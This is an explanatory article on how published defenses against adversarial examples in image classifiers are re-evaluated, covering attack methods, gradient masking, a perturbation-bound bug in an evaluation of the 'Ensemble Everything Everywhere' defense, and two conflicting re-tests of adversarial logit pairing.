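# Independent re-evaluation of published adversarial defenses, and how conflicting robustness claims are settled

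## What a robustness claim says and why two tests of it can disagree

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made small, deliberate changes so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The usual setting is image classification, where a model assigns a label to a picture. An attacker changes the pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice, and the model labels the picture "dog" even though it still plainly shows a cat. Researchers have known about this weakness in neural networks since 2013 and have proposed defenses against it ever since. These defenses change the training, the network or the handling of the input, with the aim of keeping the labels right under attack.

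The people who propose a defense normally also run the first test of it. A re-evaluation is a test by anyone else, and if it shows that the defense falls well short of its claim under the claim's own conditions, researchers call the result a break. Re-evaluations are scarce. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) estimated that about one paper re-evaluates defenses for every ten that propose one. Sometimes, though, separate groups independently test the same defense at about the same time (concurrent re-evaluations), and their numbers differ from the original paper's and from each other's.

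### What the claim contains

An accuracy figure under attack means little until the authors state what the attacker may do. This statement, called the threat model, covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker may aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Most defenses are claimed to hold in the white-box setting, where the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and how the defense works. If the defense uses randomness, the attacker knows the distribution but not the particular draw.

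The attacker's capabilities are usually defined by one number, the perturbation bound ε, which is the largest change allowed. Under the L∞ norm, ε limits the change to each colour value in the image. A bound of 8/255 means that each value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, may go up or down by at most 8 steps, though all of them may change at once. (Some papers write 0.031, which is nearly the same.) The L2 norm limits the overall size of the change instead, so an attacker can concentrate much of it in a few pixels. Carlini and colleagues concede that such bounds match real attackers poorly, but defend using them because they are precise enough for an experiment to contradict a claim, and because a model that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under looser bounds.

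A defended model's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected both for 98 defended models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with an L∞ bound of 8/255 on the attacks. The averages were 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust. The most robust model reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust, so it misclassifies about a quarter of the images under attack. The best undefended model has a clean accuracy of 99.5%.

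A testable robustness claim specifies the accuracy, the distortion limit and the attacker's access to the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives a hypothetical example of 90% accuracy under L∞ distortion of at most 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access.

### Why an attack gives only an upper limit

Robust accuracy has an exact definition, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, state as the fraction of data points that the model classifies correctly for all allowed perturbations. Write Δ for the set of allowed perturbations, and let correct(x + δ) equal 1 if the model labels the perturbed image x + δ correctly and 0 if it does not. Then

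robust accuracy = average over all images x of [ minimum over all δ in Δ of correct(x + δ) ]

Each image's score is the minimum over all allowed perturbations Δ, so if even one of them causes a wrong answer, the score is 0 and the image does not count as robust.

Evaluators can't try every perturbation, and computing the minimum exactly is NP-hard even for networks with one layer, which means that no known method does it efficiently as the problem grows. They instead run an attack, which is a search through Δ. If the search finds a perturbation that fools the model, the image is not robust. If it finds nothing, either no such perturbation exists or the attack missed it, and the evaluator scores the image as robust in both cases. Measured robust accuracy is therefore never below the true value. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues,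 2018) points out that it may be above the true value by any amount.

Certification gives a lower limit on robust accuracy. It proves, image by image, that no allowed perturbation changes the label, and certified accuracy is the share of images with such a proof. Accuracy under attack on the same images can never be lower than this share, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains for AutoAttack, a widely used standard test that consists of a fixed set of four attacks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a model for handwritten digits with a proved robust accuracy of 93.32% and measured 93.96% with AutoAttack. The model's true robust accuracy therefore lies within a 0.64-point range, which rules out the 96.38% reported in its own paper. The two limits are rarely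 this close. Proofs tend to give much lower figures than attacks do, particularly for models not trained with certification in mind, and in most disputes over a defense only upper limits are available.

Suppose two groups test the same model on the same images under the same threat model, and both attacks stay within the bound. Both results are then valid upper limits on the model's robust accuracy, and the lower one is closer to the true value. Averaging them would make no sense, and one group's failed attack is no evidence against the other's successful one. Carlini and colleagues apply this to published results: if a paper claimed 99% and later work reduced the defense's accuracy to 80%, everyone who compares against it afterwards should report 80%. Researchers often follow a simple rule, which is to accept the lower number, but the rule holds only when both results meet the conditions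 above.

### Combining two attacks, and the error of a small test

Combining two valid attack results can also give a tighter upper limit on robust accuracy than either gives alone. Suppose evaluators run attacks A and B on the same 100 images. A fools the model on 80 of them, so robust accuracy is at most 20%. B fools it on 75, which gives a limit of 25%. Both attacks succeed on 70 images, only A on 10, and only B on 5, so at least one succeeds on 85. One success is enough to show that the model is not robust on an image, so robust accuracy is at most 15%.

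The 20% and 25% figures alone do not determine that result. If B had succeeded only on images where A did, the combined limit would have stayed at 20%. If the two attacks had overlapped as little as possible, together they would have succeeded on all 100 images and left 0%. Evaluators therefore need the outcome for each image, which is why both Carlini and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the best attack per image before averaging. AutoAttack does this, and the amount by which it lowers accuracy below that of the best single attack varies. On one CIFAR-10 model tested by Croce and Hein, its four attacks separately left accuracies of 56.64%, 35.93%, 35.41% and 61.30%, and together left 34.22%. On another, the best single attack left 20.44% and the four together left 18.50%.

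Randomized defenses are harder to score because the same perturbed image may fool the model on one run and not on the next. Running an attack many times and counting any single success would understate the defense's robustness. Croce and Hein average over five runs and pick, for each image, the attack that does better on average. In some tests, Athalye and colleagues count a success only if the model errs on all ten of ten runs. Two groups with different conventions can therefore report different numbers for the same model behaviour.

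Sampling error can also make two tests disagree. In the invented example, 15% is a firm upper limit for the 100 images tested, but those images are only a sample of the test set readers want to know about. The standard error of a share p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.15 and n = 100, that is about 3.6 percentage points, which gives a rough 95% interval of 8% to 22%. On 10,000 images the standard error would shrink to about 0.36 points. If two groups each draw their own 100 images, the difference between their results has a standard error of roughly 5 points, so results of 15% and 20% are almost no evidence about whose attack is stronger. Testing on the same images removes most of this problem. A "±" in a results table may instead measure variation between runs. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues,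 2024) reports 11.3% ± 2.5 on 100 images, where 2.5 is the spread over ten runs of a randomized defense.

### How attacks search, and how defenses mislead them

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard search. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established it as the usual test. The attack starts from a random point within the bound and computes the gradient of the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is, with respect to the pixels. It moves every pixel a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has left the allowed range, and repeats:

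x ← Proj( x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)) )

Here y is the correct label, and Proj pulls the perturbed input back into the allowed set. The evaluator chooses the step size and the numbers of steps and random starts.

The most common reason this search fails is gradient masking, in which the defense's gradients mislead or stall the attack even though adversarial examples still exist within the bound. Gradient masking can result from a rounding step, randomness, or a model so confident that its gradient rounds to zero in floating-point arithmetic. Athalye and colleagues list several signs of it: single-step attacks that beat iterative ones, gradient-free attacks that beat gradient-based ones, and an attack that still fails on some images when it may change the pixels without limit.

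Expectation over transformation (EoT) is a method for attacking randomized models. A single gradient from such a model reflects one random draw, and the next gradient may point in a different direction. The attacker therefore computes the gradient many times at the same image and steps along the average, which approximates the gradient of the model's expected output.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with components that have no useful gradient. The attacker runs the real defense forwards, then replaces the component with a similar, smoother function when computing the gradient backwards. For a filter that cleans up an image and returns nearly the same image, the substitute can be a function that returns its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at every step but often good enough over many steps. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) use BPDA in *Erratum Concerning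 the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, but warn that it can also make an attack worse.

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defense after that defense is fully specified, using everything the threat model lets the attacker know. EoT and BPDA are common ingredients. The choice of loss matters as much, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues call it the key component in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They found that some defenders had used a loss whose maximum need not be an adversarial example, so even a perfect search could have failed.

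### Five sources of disagreement

Conflicting numbers for one defense can come from a weak attack, a faulty attack, a faulty re-implementation of the defense, a different model or checkpoint (a saved set of trained weights), or a different threat model. The lower number settles the conflict without further inquiry only when the cause is a weak attack.

A weak attack can be valid and still miss many of the adversarial examples that a stronger one would find. Mosbach and colleagues measured 70.6% accuracy on one handwritten-digit model under PGD with default settings and a single start. When they ran the same attack with more and larger steps and 10,000 random starts, accuracy fell to 5.0%. Both figures are correct upper limits on the model's robust accuracy, but the first is so high that it is nearly worthless. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still describes robustness evaluations as particularly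 sensitive to attack configuration and implementation.

When two tests disagree, the lower robustness figure can be wrong if the attack that produced it broke the rules of the test. The first version of the report by Zhang and colleagues contained results from a program that let perturbations grow to ten times the bound. Only checking the perturbed images reveals such an error, and the corrected version recommends saving them to disk and using a separate script to test them against the original defense. If an attack stays within the bound but fails because of a programming mistake, its result is still a valid, though useless, upper limit on the defense's robustness.

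If evaluators re-implement a defense incorrectly, they attack something other than the defense. Dhillon and Carlini explain that this happened in the 2018 obfuscated gradients study, whose copy of one defense did not average outputs over repeated runs. A low robustness score for a faulty copy puts no upper limit on the robustness of the actual defense, so settling the disagreement requires comparing the code.

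A subtler mismatch arises when two groups test different models or checkpoints, since both may have worked without error. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the models released with a defense. The defense's authors acknowledged the result but replied that their paper's figures came from other models, which they had not released. The lower number holds for the released models, but whether it carries over to the unreleased ones is a matter of judgement until someone can test them. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues ask authors to publish the exact model they evaluated.

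Robustness figures obtained under different threat models measure different things. If a defense is claimed to withstand L2 changes up to 1.5 and someone defeats it with small L∞ changes, Carlini and colleagues call that useful research but not a break, because the claim didn't cover such changes. Some results do carry over, but only in one direction. Every perturbation within 4/255 is also within 8/255, so a successful attack at the smaller bound counts against a claim at the larger one, but not the reverse. Likewise, a successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so withstanding only targeted attacks is a weaker result than withstanding both.

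## Ensemble Everything Everywhere: two concurrent evaluations and a bug in one of them

In August 2024, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defense for image classifiers that needs no adversarial training, the standard but compute-intensive method of training a model on attacked images with their correct labels. The paper reported robust accuracies close to the best on the public RobustBench leaderboard, and above the best on one dataset. Two groups attacked the defense that autumn. One of them published near-zero accuracies that resulted from a programming error, but the corrected accuracies were still far below the paper's claim. A weak attack and a mismatch of models also contributed to the dispute.

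### Noisy copies, inner layers and CrossMax

Human vision inspired the defense. The eye moves constantly, so a person recognises an object from a stream of slightly different views. Fort and Lakshminarayanan imitate this by giving the network several degraded copies of the picture at once. A CIFAR image is 32 pixels square with three colour channels. The defense makes versions at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, scales them all to full size and stacks them into one twelve-channel input. Each version also gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour.

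"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" builds its classifier from ResNet152, a standard network already trained on a large photo collection. It replaces the first and last layers to fit the new input and labels, then trains the network further at a very low learning rate. In the paper's tests, higher rates could give equally good clean accuracy, but only low rates gave substantial robustness.

The next ingredient uses the network's intermediate layers. A small classifier attached to any layer (a linear probe) can predict an image's label from that layer's activity alone. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the final output so that the network classified a dog as a car, the probes on most earlier layers still predicted "dog". Attacks on early layers likewise had little effect on middle and late ones. They therefore combined the layers' predictions into what they called a self-ensemble, so that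 an attacker would have to fool many layers with the same small perturbation. However, their layer experiments attacked only one layer at a time, so they don't show how hard it is to fool many layers at once when an attacker tries to.

A vote by plain averaging would be easy to manipulate, because one layer with an enormous score for the wrong class could outweigh all the others. CrossMax is their rule for preventing this. It works on the raw class scores (logits) in three steps:

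1. From each predictor's scores, subtract that predictor's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any predictor now gives that class.
3. For each class, take the median across predictors. For layers of one network, take a fixed rank such as the third-highest instead, because early layers are less accurate than late ones.

In this invented example, three predictors score an image of a cat, and an attack has completely fooled predictor C. Each cell lists the scores for cat, dog and car, in that order.

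| Predictor | Raw scores | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 2, 0 | 0, −2, −4 | 0, −2, −2 |
| B | 3, 2, 1 | 0, −1, −2 | 0, −1, 0 |
| C (fooled) | 1, 12, 0 | −11, 0, −12 | −11, 0, −10 |

Averaging the raw scores gives 2.7 for cat, 5.3 for dog and 0.3 for car, so the attacker needs only one of the three predictors to win. The medians after step 2 are 0 for cat, −1 for dog and −2 for car, so the answer is cat. Raising C's dog score from 12 to 100 would change nothing, because step 1 subtracts that score from itself.

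A plain median would also have classified this image correctly, but the subtractions made a large difference in experiments. With ten separately trained networks and a bound of 4/255, Fort and Lakshminarayanan measured 22% robust accuracy with both subtractions in the order above, 4% with neither, and 0% with the order reversed.

The example also shows why such a rule can hinder a gradient-based attack. The combined scores put cat ahead of dog by 1, and that gap depends entirely on predictor B. Small changes to the scores of A or C don't affect the gap, so its gradient carries no information about them. Once the attack has moved B's scores far enough, a different predictor may determine the median, which changes the useful direction for the attack. With random noise in the input, the predictor that matters can also change from one run to the next. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this shifting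 target as a strength of the method, a game of cat and mouse for the attacker, but it also makes robustness harder to measure with an attack.

### The claim of 72% and 48%

"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, under L∞ changes of at most 8/255. The best leaderboard entries at the time were 73.71% and 42.67%. With a little adversarial training, the paper's figures rose to about 78% and 51%.

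Both headline numbers are for the largest version of the defense, which uses CrossMax again to combine three self-ensembles from separate training runs. A single self-ensemble did worse on CIFAR-10. The table gives the results Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported without adversarial training. All values are percentages except the number of images.

| Dataset and model | Images | Clean | Headline robust accuracy | After the last attack |
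|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one self-ensemble | 128 | 87.14 | 53.12 | 43.75 |
| CIFAR-10, three self-ensembles | 128 | 90.20 | 71.88 | 68.75 |
| CIFAR-100, one self-ensemble | 512 | 65.71 | 46.29 | 30.08 |
| CIFAR-100, three self-ensembles | 512 | 67.71 | 48.16 | 37.32 |

The last two columns differ, apparently because the defense is random. AutoAttack's setting for randomized models runs two attacks in turn and records the accuracy after each. The headline figure seems to come from feeding the attacked images back into the network, where new random noise can lead it to correctly classify an image that had fooled it during the attack. The lower column isn't necessarily right, because a single successful attack may be luck. On CIFAR-100, the choice of column moves the defense from more than five points above the leaderboard's best model to more than five points below it.

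The samples were also small. The 71.88% result on 128 images has a standard error of about 4 points, which gives a rough 95% interval of 64% to 80%. That uncertainty makes a ranking on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard nearly meaningless, but it is too small to explain what happened later.

The choice of attack mattered more. Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran AutoAttack at its default settings and, for fairness, deliberately did no tuning with the randomized version. This is reasonable for a leaderboard, since every entry faces the same test, but much less so for measuring the defense's true robust accuracy, because no component of AutoAttack is designed to target CrossMax, the layer probes or the four resolutions.

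"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" offered one experiment as evidence against gradient masking. On a CIFAR-100 self-ensemble with light adversarial training, replacing the ranking step of CrossMax with a plain average reduced robust accuracy from 57.81% to 39.06%. The paper argued that accuracy would have fallen much further if the robustness had come from accidental masking. The experiment is evidence that the ranking step was not the only source of the measured robustness. But masking from other parts of the defense remained possible, because every variant kept the random noise and shifts, and the adversarial training would have provided some real robustness under any aggregation rule.

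Their other evidence was visual. Attacks on an ordinary network produce what looks like noise, but attacks on this defense produced recognisable changes: a pear split into two apples, a cloud became a snowy mountain, and an elephant turned green and spiky like a dinosaur. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed an "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis" that a model whose attacks usually look meaningful to people will also be robust. However, these attacks could change each pixel by up to 128/255, sixteen times the bound in the robustness claim. The pictures show how the model responds to large changes, but provide little evidence about the smaller ones that the claim covers.

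### Two groups attack the defense

Christian Schlarmann, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein were the first to challenge the claim publicly, in a comment on OpenReview, a website where conferences handle submissions and reviews. Croce and Hein had created AutoAttack, the test the claim was based on.

On 22 November 2024, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr followed with a short report, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, which put the defense's robust accuracy at 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100. They cited the OpenReview comment, so they knew about the first evaluation even though the two were concurrent. The defenders, Fort and Lakshminarayanan, had thanked Carlini in their paper for useful discussions.

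In their November report, Zhang and colleagues traced the high original scores to gradient masking, caused by both the defense's randomness and its way of combining predictions. Part of their evidence came from a test that Zimmermann and others had devised in 2022 to check whether an attack works. Like a unit test in software engineering, it uses a case where the right answer is known in advance. The evaluator slightly modifies the defended network so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example within the bound, then runs the attack on the modified network. A sound attack should find these examples almost every time. If it doesn't, its failures on the unmodified network are not evidence of robustness.

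The test has a good record on past defenses. Zimmermann and others examined thirteen, and the original evaluations of eleven failed the test, while the stronger attacks that later broke those defenses passed. On *Ensemble everything everywhere* the pass rate was 60%, meaning the attack missed about two in five adversarial examples that were certain to exist. An attack with that miss rate could easily leave a measured accuracy of 48% on a model with little real robustness.

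A low pass rate shows that the attack is weak, so it could not by itself show how robust the model was. It did show that the original figures were uninformative as upper limits on robustness, and this conclusion did not depend on the November attack numbers. The error described next, an oversized perturbation, cannot explain the 60% pass rate. Even if it had also affected the unit test, it would have made the planted examples easier to find and raised the pass rate.

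### How each round moved the limit

Fort (2025) describes how he found the bug in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Before the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, he tried to reproduce the November results with his own attack, which tracked the size of each perturbation, but his results did not match. He then read the evaluators' code, which was in a private repository, and saw that their perturbations were growing past the bound.

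The attack ran up to twenty rounds by default, each a complete PGD search. Each round worked correctly on its own, cutting back any pixel that had moved more than 8/255 from the image the round started with. The mistake was in the loop around the search, which passed each round's output to the next as if it were the original image. Each new round could therefore move a pixel by up to another 8/255.

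Take a pixel with value 60. Under the threat model it may end anywhere from 52 to 68. Suppose the attack wants it brighter:

- Round 1 starts from 60 and ends at 68, which is allowed.
- Round 2 treats 68 as the original value, permits anything from 60 to 76, and ends at 76. The pixel has now moved by 16.
- Round 3 ends at 84, and so on. After round 20 the pixel can stand at 220, a change of 160.

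In symbols, let x₀ be the original image and xₙ the output of round n. The threat model requires |xₙ − x₀| ≤ ε at every pixel. The program enforced |xₙ − xₙ₋₁| ≤ ε instead. Adding up the rounds gives only

|xₙ − x₀| ≤ |x₁ − x₀| + |x₂ − x₁| + … + |xₙ − xₙ₋₁| ≤ nε

which is 8n/255, or 160/255 for n = 20.

When Fort replicated the code, the largest change was 8/255 after the first round, about 15.8/255 after the second, 23.6/255 after the third and 30.5/255 after the fourth, very close to that ceiling. His paper shows one attacked image with a change of 83/255. This accumulation also reconciles Zhang and colleagues' description of perturbations up to ten times the bound with Fort's of up to twenty. The loop permits the higher figure if all twenty rounds push one pixel the same way, and the 83/255 example is a little over ten times the bound.

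The bug affected only the results that later rounds of the attack added to the November report. A single round stayed within 8/255, so any result from one round was valid, and so was any success that the longer attack achieved in its first round. The bug did affect the two headline figures, 3.5% and 0.3%, because they included the later rounds, which targeted the images that had survived so far.

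The evaluators conceded the point quickly. Fort quotes a 10 December email from Zhang that says, "After reviewing the code, I agree with your assessment." Two days later Tramèr acknowledged the error publicly, writing, "This was an unfortunate mistake, sorry about that." One reader with access to the code and a strong reason to check it was enough to get the error corrected. In an earlier case, a mistaken claim to have broken a defense stood for much longer before it was resolved in a joint erratum.

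### A check outside the attack

This bug would have been easy to miss even when checking for it. A bound check inside the PGD routine would have passed in every round, because the routine measured the perturbation from the image it received in that round. The near-zero accuracy would not have looked suspicious either, since that is the usual result when researchers break a defense. Looking at some of the images would have helped, because a change of 83/255 is plainly visible, but it is easy to run an attack on hundreds of images without opening one.

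The separate checking script that Zhang and colleagues adopted shares no code with the attack. It loads the saved images and the untouched test images, confirms that no pixel differs by more than ε, and runs the original defense on the saved images to see whether they fool it. An adaptive attack may use substitute gradients, surrogate models, restarts and any number of rounds, and any of these may contain mistakes. But if a saved image is within the bound and the original defense mislabels it, it is an adversarial example however it was produced.

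For a randomized defense, the script has to run the model several times on each image. The script cannot detect a bug that makes the attack too weak, but the Zimmermann test is meant to detect that kind of failure, so the two checks complement each other.

### The merged report

The two evaluating groups then replaced the November text with a joint report under a more neutral title, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They opened it with a notice of the correction, explained the bug and thanked Fort for finding it. For each image, they used whichever group's attack did better.

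| Dataset | Claimed (largest model) | November 2024, with the bug | Merged report, best of both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 3.5% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 0.3% | 13.6% |

The last two columns give a lower bound on the effect of the error. Neither group's attack alone can reduce accuracy further than the two combined, so the corrected November attack must leave at least 10.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. If nothing else about the test changed, the oversized perturbations had lowered the reported accuracy by at least 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 points on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, that was nearly all of the accuracy the defense actually retained under these attacks.

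The correction matters much less for the original claim. Zhang and colleagues tested on samples of 100 images, so the standard errors are a little over 3 points and the rough 95% intervals run from 5% to 17% on CIFAR-10 and from 7% to 20% on CIFAR-100, far below the claimed 72% and 48%. Having two groups evaluate the defense was useful because, when the bug undermined the November figures, a second attack without the bug was already available to re-estimate robustness.

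Both sides were partly right. Fort was right that the near-zero figures were invalid and that the defense retained some robustness under the attacks tried so far. An undefended network has almost none at this bound. In the defense's own paper, ordinary ensembles of ten networks dropped to about 0%. The evaluators were right that the defense did not perform as claimed. The 10.9% and 13.6% figures are upper limits, so a better attack may still lower them.

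### Fort's stronger model

Fort argued that the public model was not a fair test. The evaluators had attacked a version he had released as a quick demonstration in an online notebook. For his own evaluation, he used a self-ensemble of all 54 layers of ResNet152, which he calls significantly stronger, with attacks that stayed within 8/255. He reports a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 but does not give the number of images or the details of the attack.

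The two results are compatible because they concern different models. Extending the evaluators' numbers to the three-part ensemble behind the headline claims is a judgement, but it seems safe. The larger model uses the same noisy inputs and CrossMax rule, which the tests had identified as sources of gradient masking.

Fort's figure of "above 20%" also weakens the original claim. It comes from the defender's own attack and is only an upper limit on the defense's robustness. The closest match in the 2024 paper is the single self-ensemble on CIFAR-100, with a reported 46.29%. If "above 20%" means a figure in the low twenties, more than half of the claimed robustness disappeared under an attack written for the defense. Fort concludes that the defense has "some vulnerability" to such attacks and that its robustness is "non-trivial", a much more modest claim than a place at the top of the leaderboard.

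### Perturbations that change what people see

Robustness benchmarks assume that a change of 8/255 never alters what an image shows. Fort also argues in the note that this assumption does not hold for his defense. In a November 2024 lecture at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, he showed the audience two images that had fooled the model, one changed from house to road and the other from sea to mountain, and gave them a short list of classes to choose from. Most of the audience picked the same wrong answers as the model. He argues that if an attack has really turned a picture of a house into a picture of a road, the benchmark should not score the answer "road" as a mistake.

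There is some basis for the idea, because CIFAR images are tiny and often blurry, and some are hard to name even before anyone alters them. The 2024 paper had similar examples from its strongest model, including a blurry stingray that looked like a shrew after shading was added. In principle, the definition of an adversarial example already allows for the objection, because it requires that the image still plainly show the original object.

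However, the evidence is weak. Two images chosen by the defense's author cannot show how often this happens, and a short list of options steers people towards the intended answer. The note mentions no comparison in which people labelled the unaltered images under the same conditions. Its claim also changes, from perturbations that "not infrequently" affect human perception to a defense that "often" fails in ways that match it.

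In the merged report, 13.6% of CIFAR-100 images remain robust, so the attacks succeed on about 86 in 100. For the argument to bring the score back up to 48%, people would have to agree with the model's label on about 34 of those 86, or two in every five. A study could test this by showing people a random sample of the attacked images, mixed with the originals, and asking them to choose from the full list of classes. The same allowance would then have to apply to every other model on the leaderboard, since attacks on adversarially trained models may sometimes produce convincing images too.

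The 2025 note is also in some tension with the earlier paper. In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan took meaningful-looking attacks as a sign that the model would be robust, but in the 2025 note they help explain why it was less robust than first measured. Both could be true if nearly all successful attacks changed what people see, but the hypothesis would then need a different measure of robustness from the one in the original claim.

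### What readers of each paper now find

The defense appeared at NeurIPS 2024 as a workshop poster, not in the main conference. It does not seem to have a later conference version. The bibliography site ML Anthology, on its page *Fort, Stanislav*, lists the defense only under the 2024 workshops, and Fort's entry for the ICLR 2025 conference is a different paper, about attacks on language models. The computer-science index dblp, under *Stanislav Fort*, lists both the defense and the 2025 note as preprints.

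The evaluators put the correction in the new version of their report, in a notice ahead of the results. The first version's listing still has its original title and the finding that the defense "is not robust". The correction changed the numbers behind that finding but not the finding itself. Fort's note had to cite the first version to document the error, so readers who follow the reference must then open the later version to find the corrected figures.

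The abstract on the NeurIPS workshop page for Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* still gives 72% and 48%, without mentioning either evaluation or Fort's own lower figure.

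## Adversarial logit pairing: two evaluations with different verdicts

In 2018, two groups separately re-tested a defense called adversarial logit pairing (ALP) and published conclusions that seem to contradict each other. In July, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye measured a robust accuracy of 0.6%. In October, Mosbach and colleagues concluded that ALP may provide some robustness, though much less than the ALP paper claimed. The two groups had mostly tested different models on different datasets, and they agreed about the models that ALP's developers had released.

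### What logit pairing adds to training

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow set out to make adversarial training work on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand classes. Nothing in ordinary adversarial training tells the model that an attacked image is a near-copy of one particular clean image. ALP supplies this information by penalising the model when its logits (raw class scores) for the two images differ:

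ALP loss = J + λ · average over i of d( z(xᵢ), z(x̃ᵢ) )

J is the usual adversarial training loss on a mixture of clean and attacked images, and z(xᵢ) and z(x̃ᵢ) are the logits of a clean image and its attacked copy. The function d measures the distance between them, for instance by adding up squared differences, and λ sets the weight of the pairing term.

Suppose a model scores a clean picture of a cat 5 for cat and 1 for dog, and its attacked copy 3 for cat and 2 for dog. The model labels both correctly, but the pairing term still adds a penalty of (5 − 3)² + (1 − 2)² = 5. Training can lower this penalty as intended, by making the model respond to the attacked copy as it does to the original. It can also lower the penalty by shrinking all the scores. Halving the four scores here cuts it to 1.25 without changing either label.

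Clean logit pairing (CLP) needs no attacked images at all. It adds random noise to the training images, pairs them up at random and penalises differences between the logits in each pair. Two random pictures usually show different things, so there is no obvious reason why their logits should match. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Kannan and colleagues first used CLP to find out what pairing contributes without adversarial training. It worked surprisingly well in their tests, and they went on to logit squeezing, which drops the pairs and penalises large logits directly:

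squeezing loss = J(clean) + λ · average over i of ‖z(xᵢ)‖

Logit squeezing and CLP were attractive because they add almost nothing to training time, while adversarial training with a k-step attack takes roughly k times as long as normal training. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, Kannan and colleagues reported 86.4% robust accuracy for logit squeezing and 93.2% for adversarial training. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, CLP reached 39.1% and adversarial training 44.4%. They hoped that CLP would lead to further defenses that are "essentially free". However, training with random noise alone, without a logit penalty, raised accuracy under PGD on MNIST from nearly zero to about 25%, which might have made them more cautious.

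### The ImageNet claim

Kannan and colleagues' main result was that ALP raised the best robust accuracy on ImageNet under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. The 27.9% came from InceptionV3, a standard image classifier, which kept a clean accuracy of 72%. ResNet-101 reached 30.2%.

The attacker in these tests had full access to the model and could change each pixel by up to 16/255 under the L∞ norm, twice the bound common on CIFAR-10. The attacks were targeted. This is defensible on ImageNet, where many classes are nearly alike and an untargeted attack can succeed by making the model mistake one breed of terrier for another, but robustness to targeted attacks is a weaker claim than robustness to untargeted ones.

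The attack also ran for at most ten steps, although the threat model doesn't limit how many steps an attacker can take. Ten steps of 2/255, the baseline that Mosbach and colleagues later used, can move a pixel by at most 20/255. That is enough to reach the edge of the allowed range from the pixel's original value, but it may not be enough from a random start, because the range is 32/255 wide and a pixel that starts near one edge can't reach the other. Even when the distance is short enough, an attack that starts in a poor direction has few steps left to correct it.

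Kannan and colleagues cautioned that they had no proof that the true robustness was close to what they had measured, and that others might develop attacks against the defense.

### The attack on a released model

Kannan and colleagues released code and some trained models in July 2018, and Engstrom and colleagues published their evaluation the same month. They built their test on the official code, so they didn't risk introducing errors by re-implementing the defense. The model they attacked was a released ResNet-v2-50, trained with ALP on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, and not the InceptionV3 network behind the 27.9% figure.

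The re-evaluation kept the bound of 16/255 and ran PGD for longer, which reduced accuracy to 0.6%. The documentation of its code, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, gives an even lower accuracy, 0.1%, along with a 98.6% success rate for targeted attacks with randomly chosen target labels. The targeted result is more damaging because it shows that the defense failed at the easier task originally set for it. If an attack can push 98.6% of images into a wrong class chosen beforehand, the model can classify at most 1.4% of them correctly.

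Engstrom and colleagues then looked at why the original attack had done so badly. They plotted the model's loss as they changed an image along two directions, the gradient direction and a random one. For an undefended model, the loss tends to rise fairly smoothly away from the image. With ALP, the loss surface was bumpier, and moving away from the image sometimes lowered the loss at first. A short gradient search can get stuck on such a surface even when adversarial examples exist a little further away.

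They also offered an explanation based on the training objective. Adversarial training, in the form Mądry and colleagues established, is a min-max problem. For each image, it finds the allowed perturbation that most increases the loss on the correct label, then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* recounts two differences in ALP that may leave it less robust than plain adversarial training: its loss also counts clean images, and its training attacks were targeted. The perturbation that makes a cat look most like a bus may not be the one that makes it look least like a cat, so targeted attacks do not necessarily train the model on its worst case.

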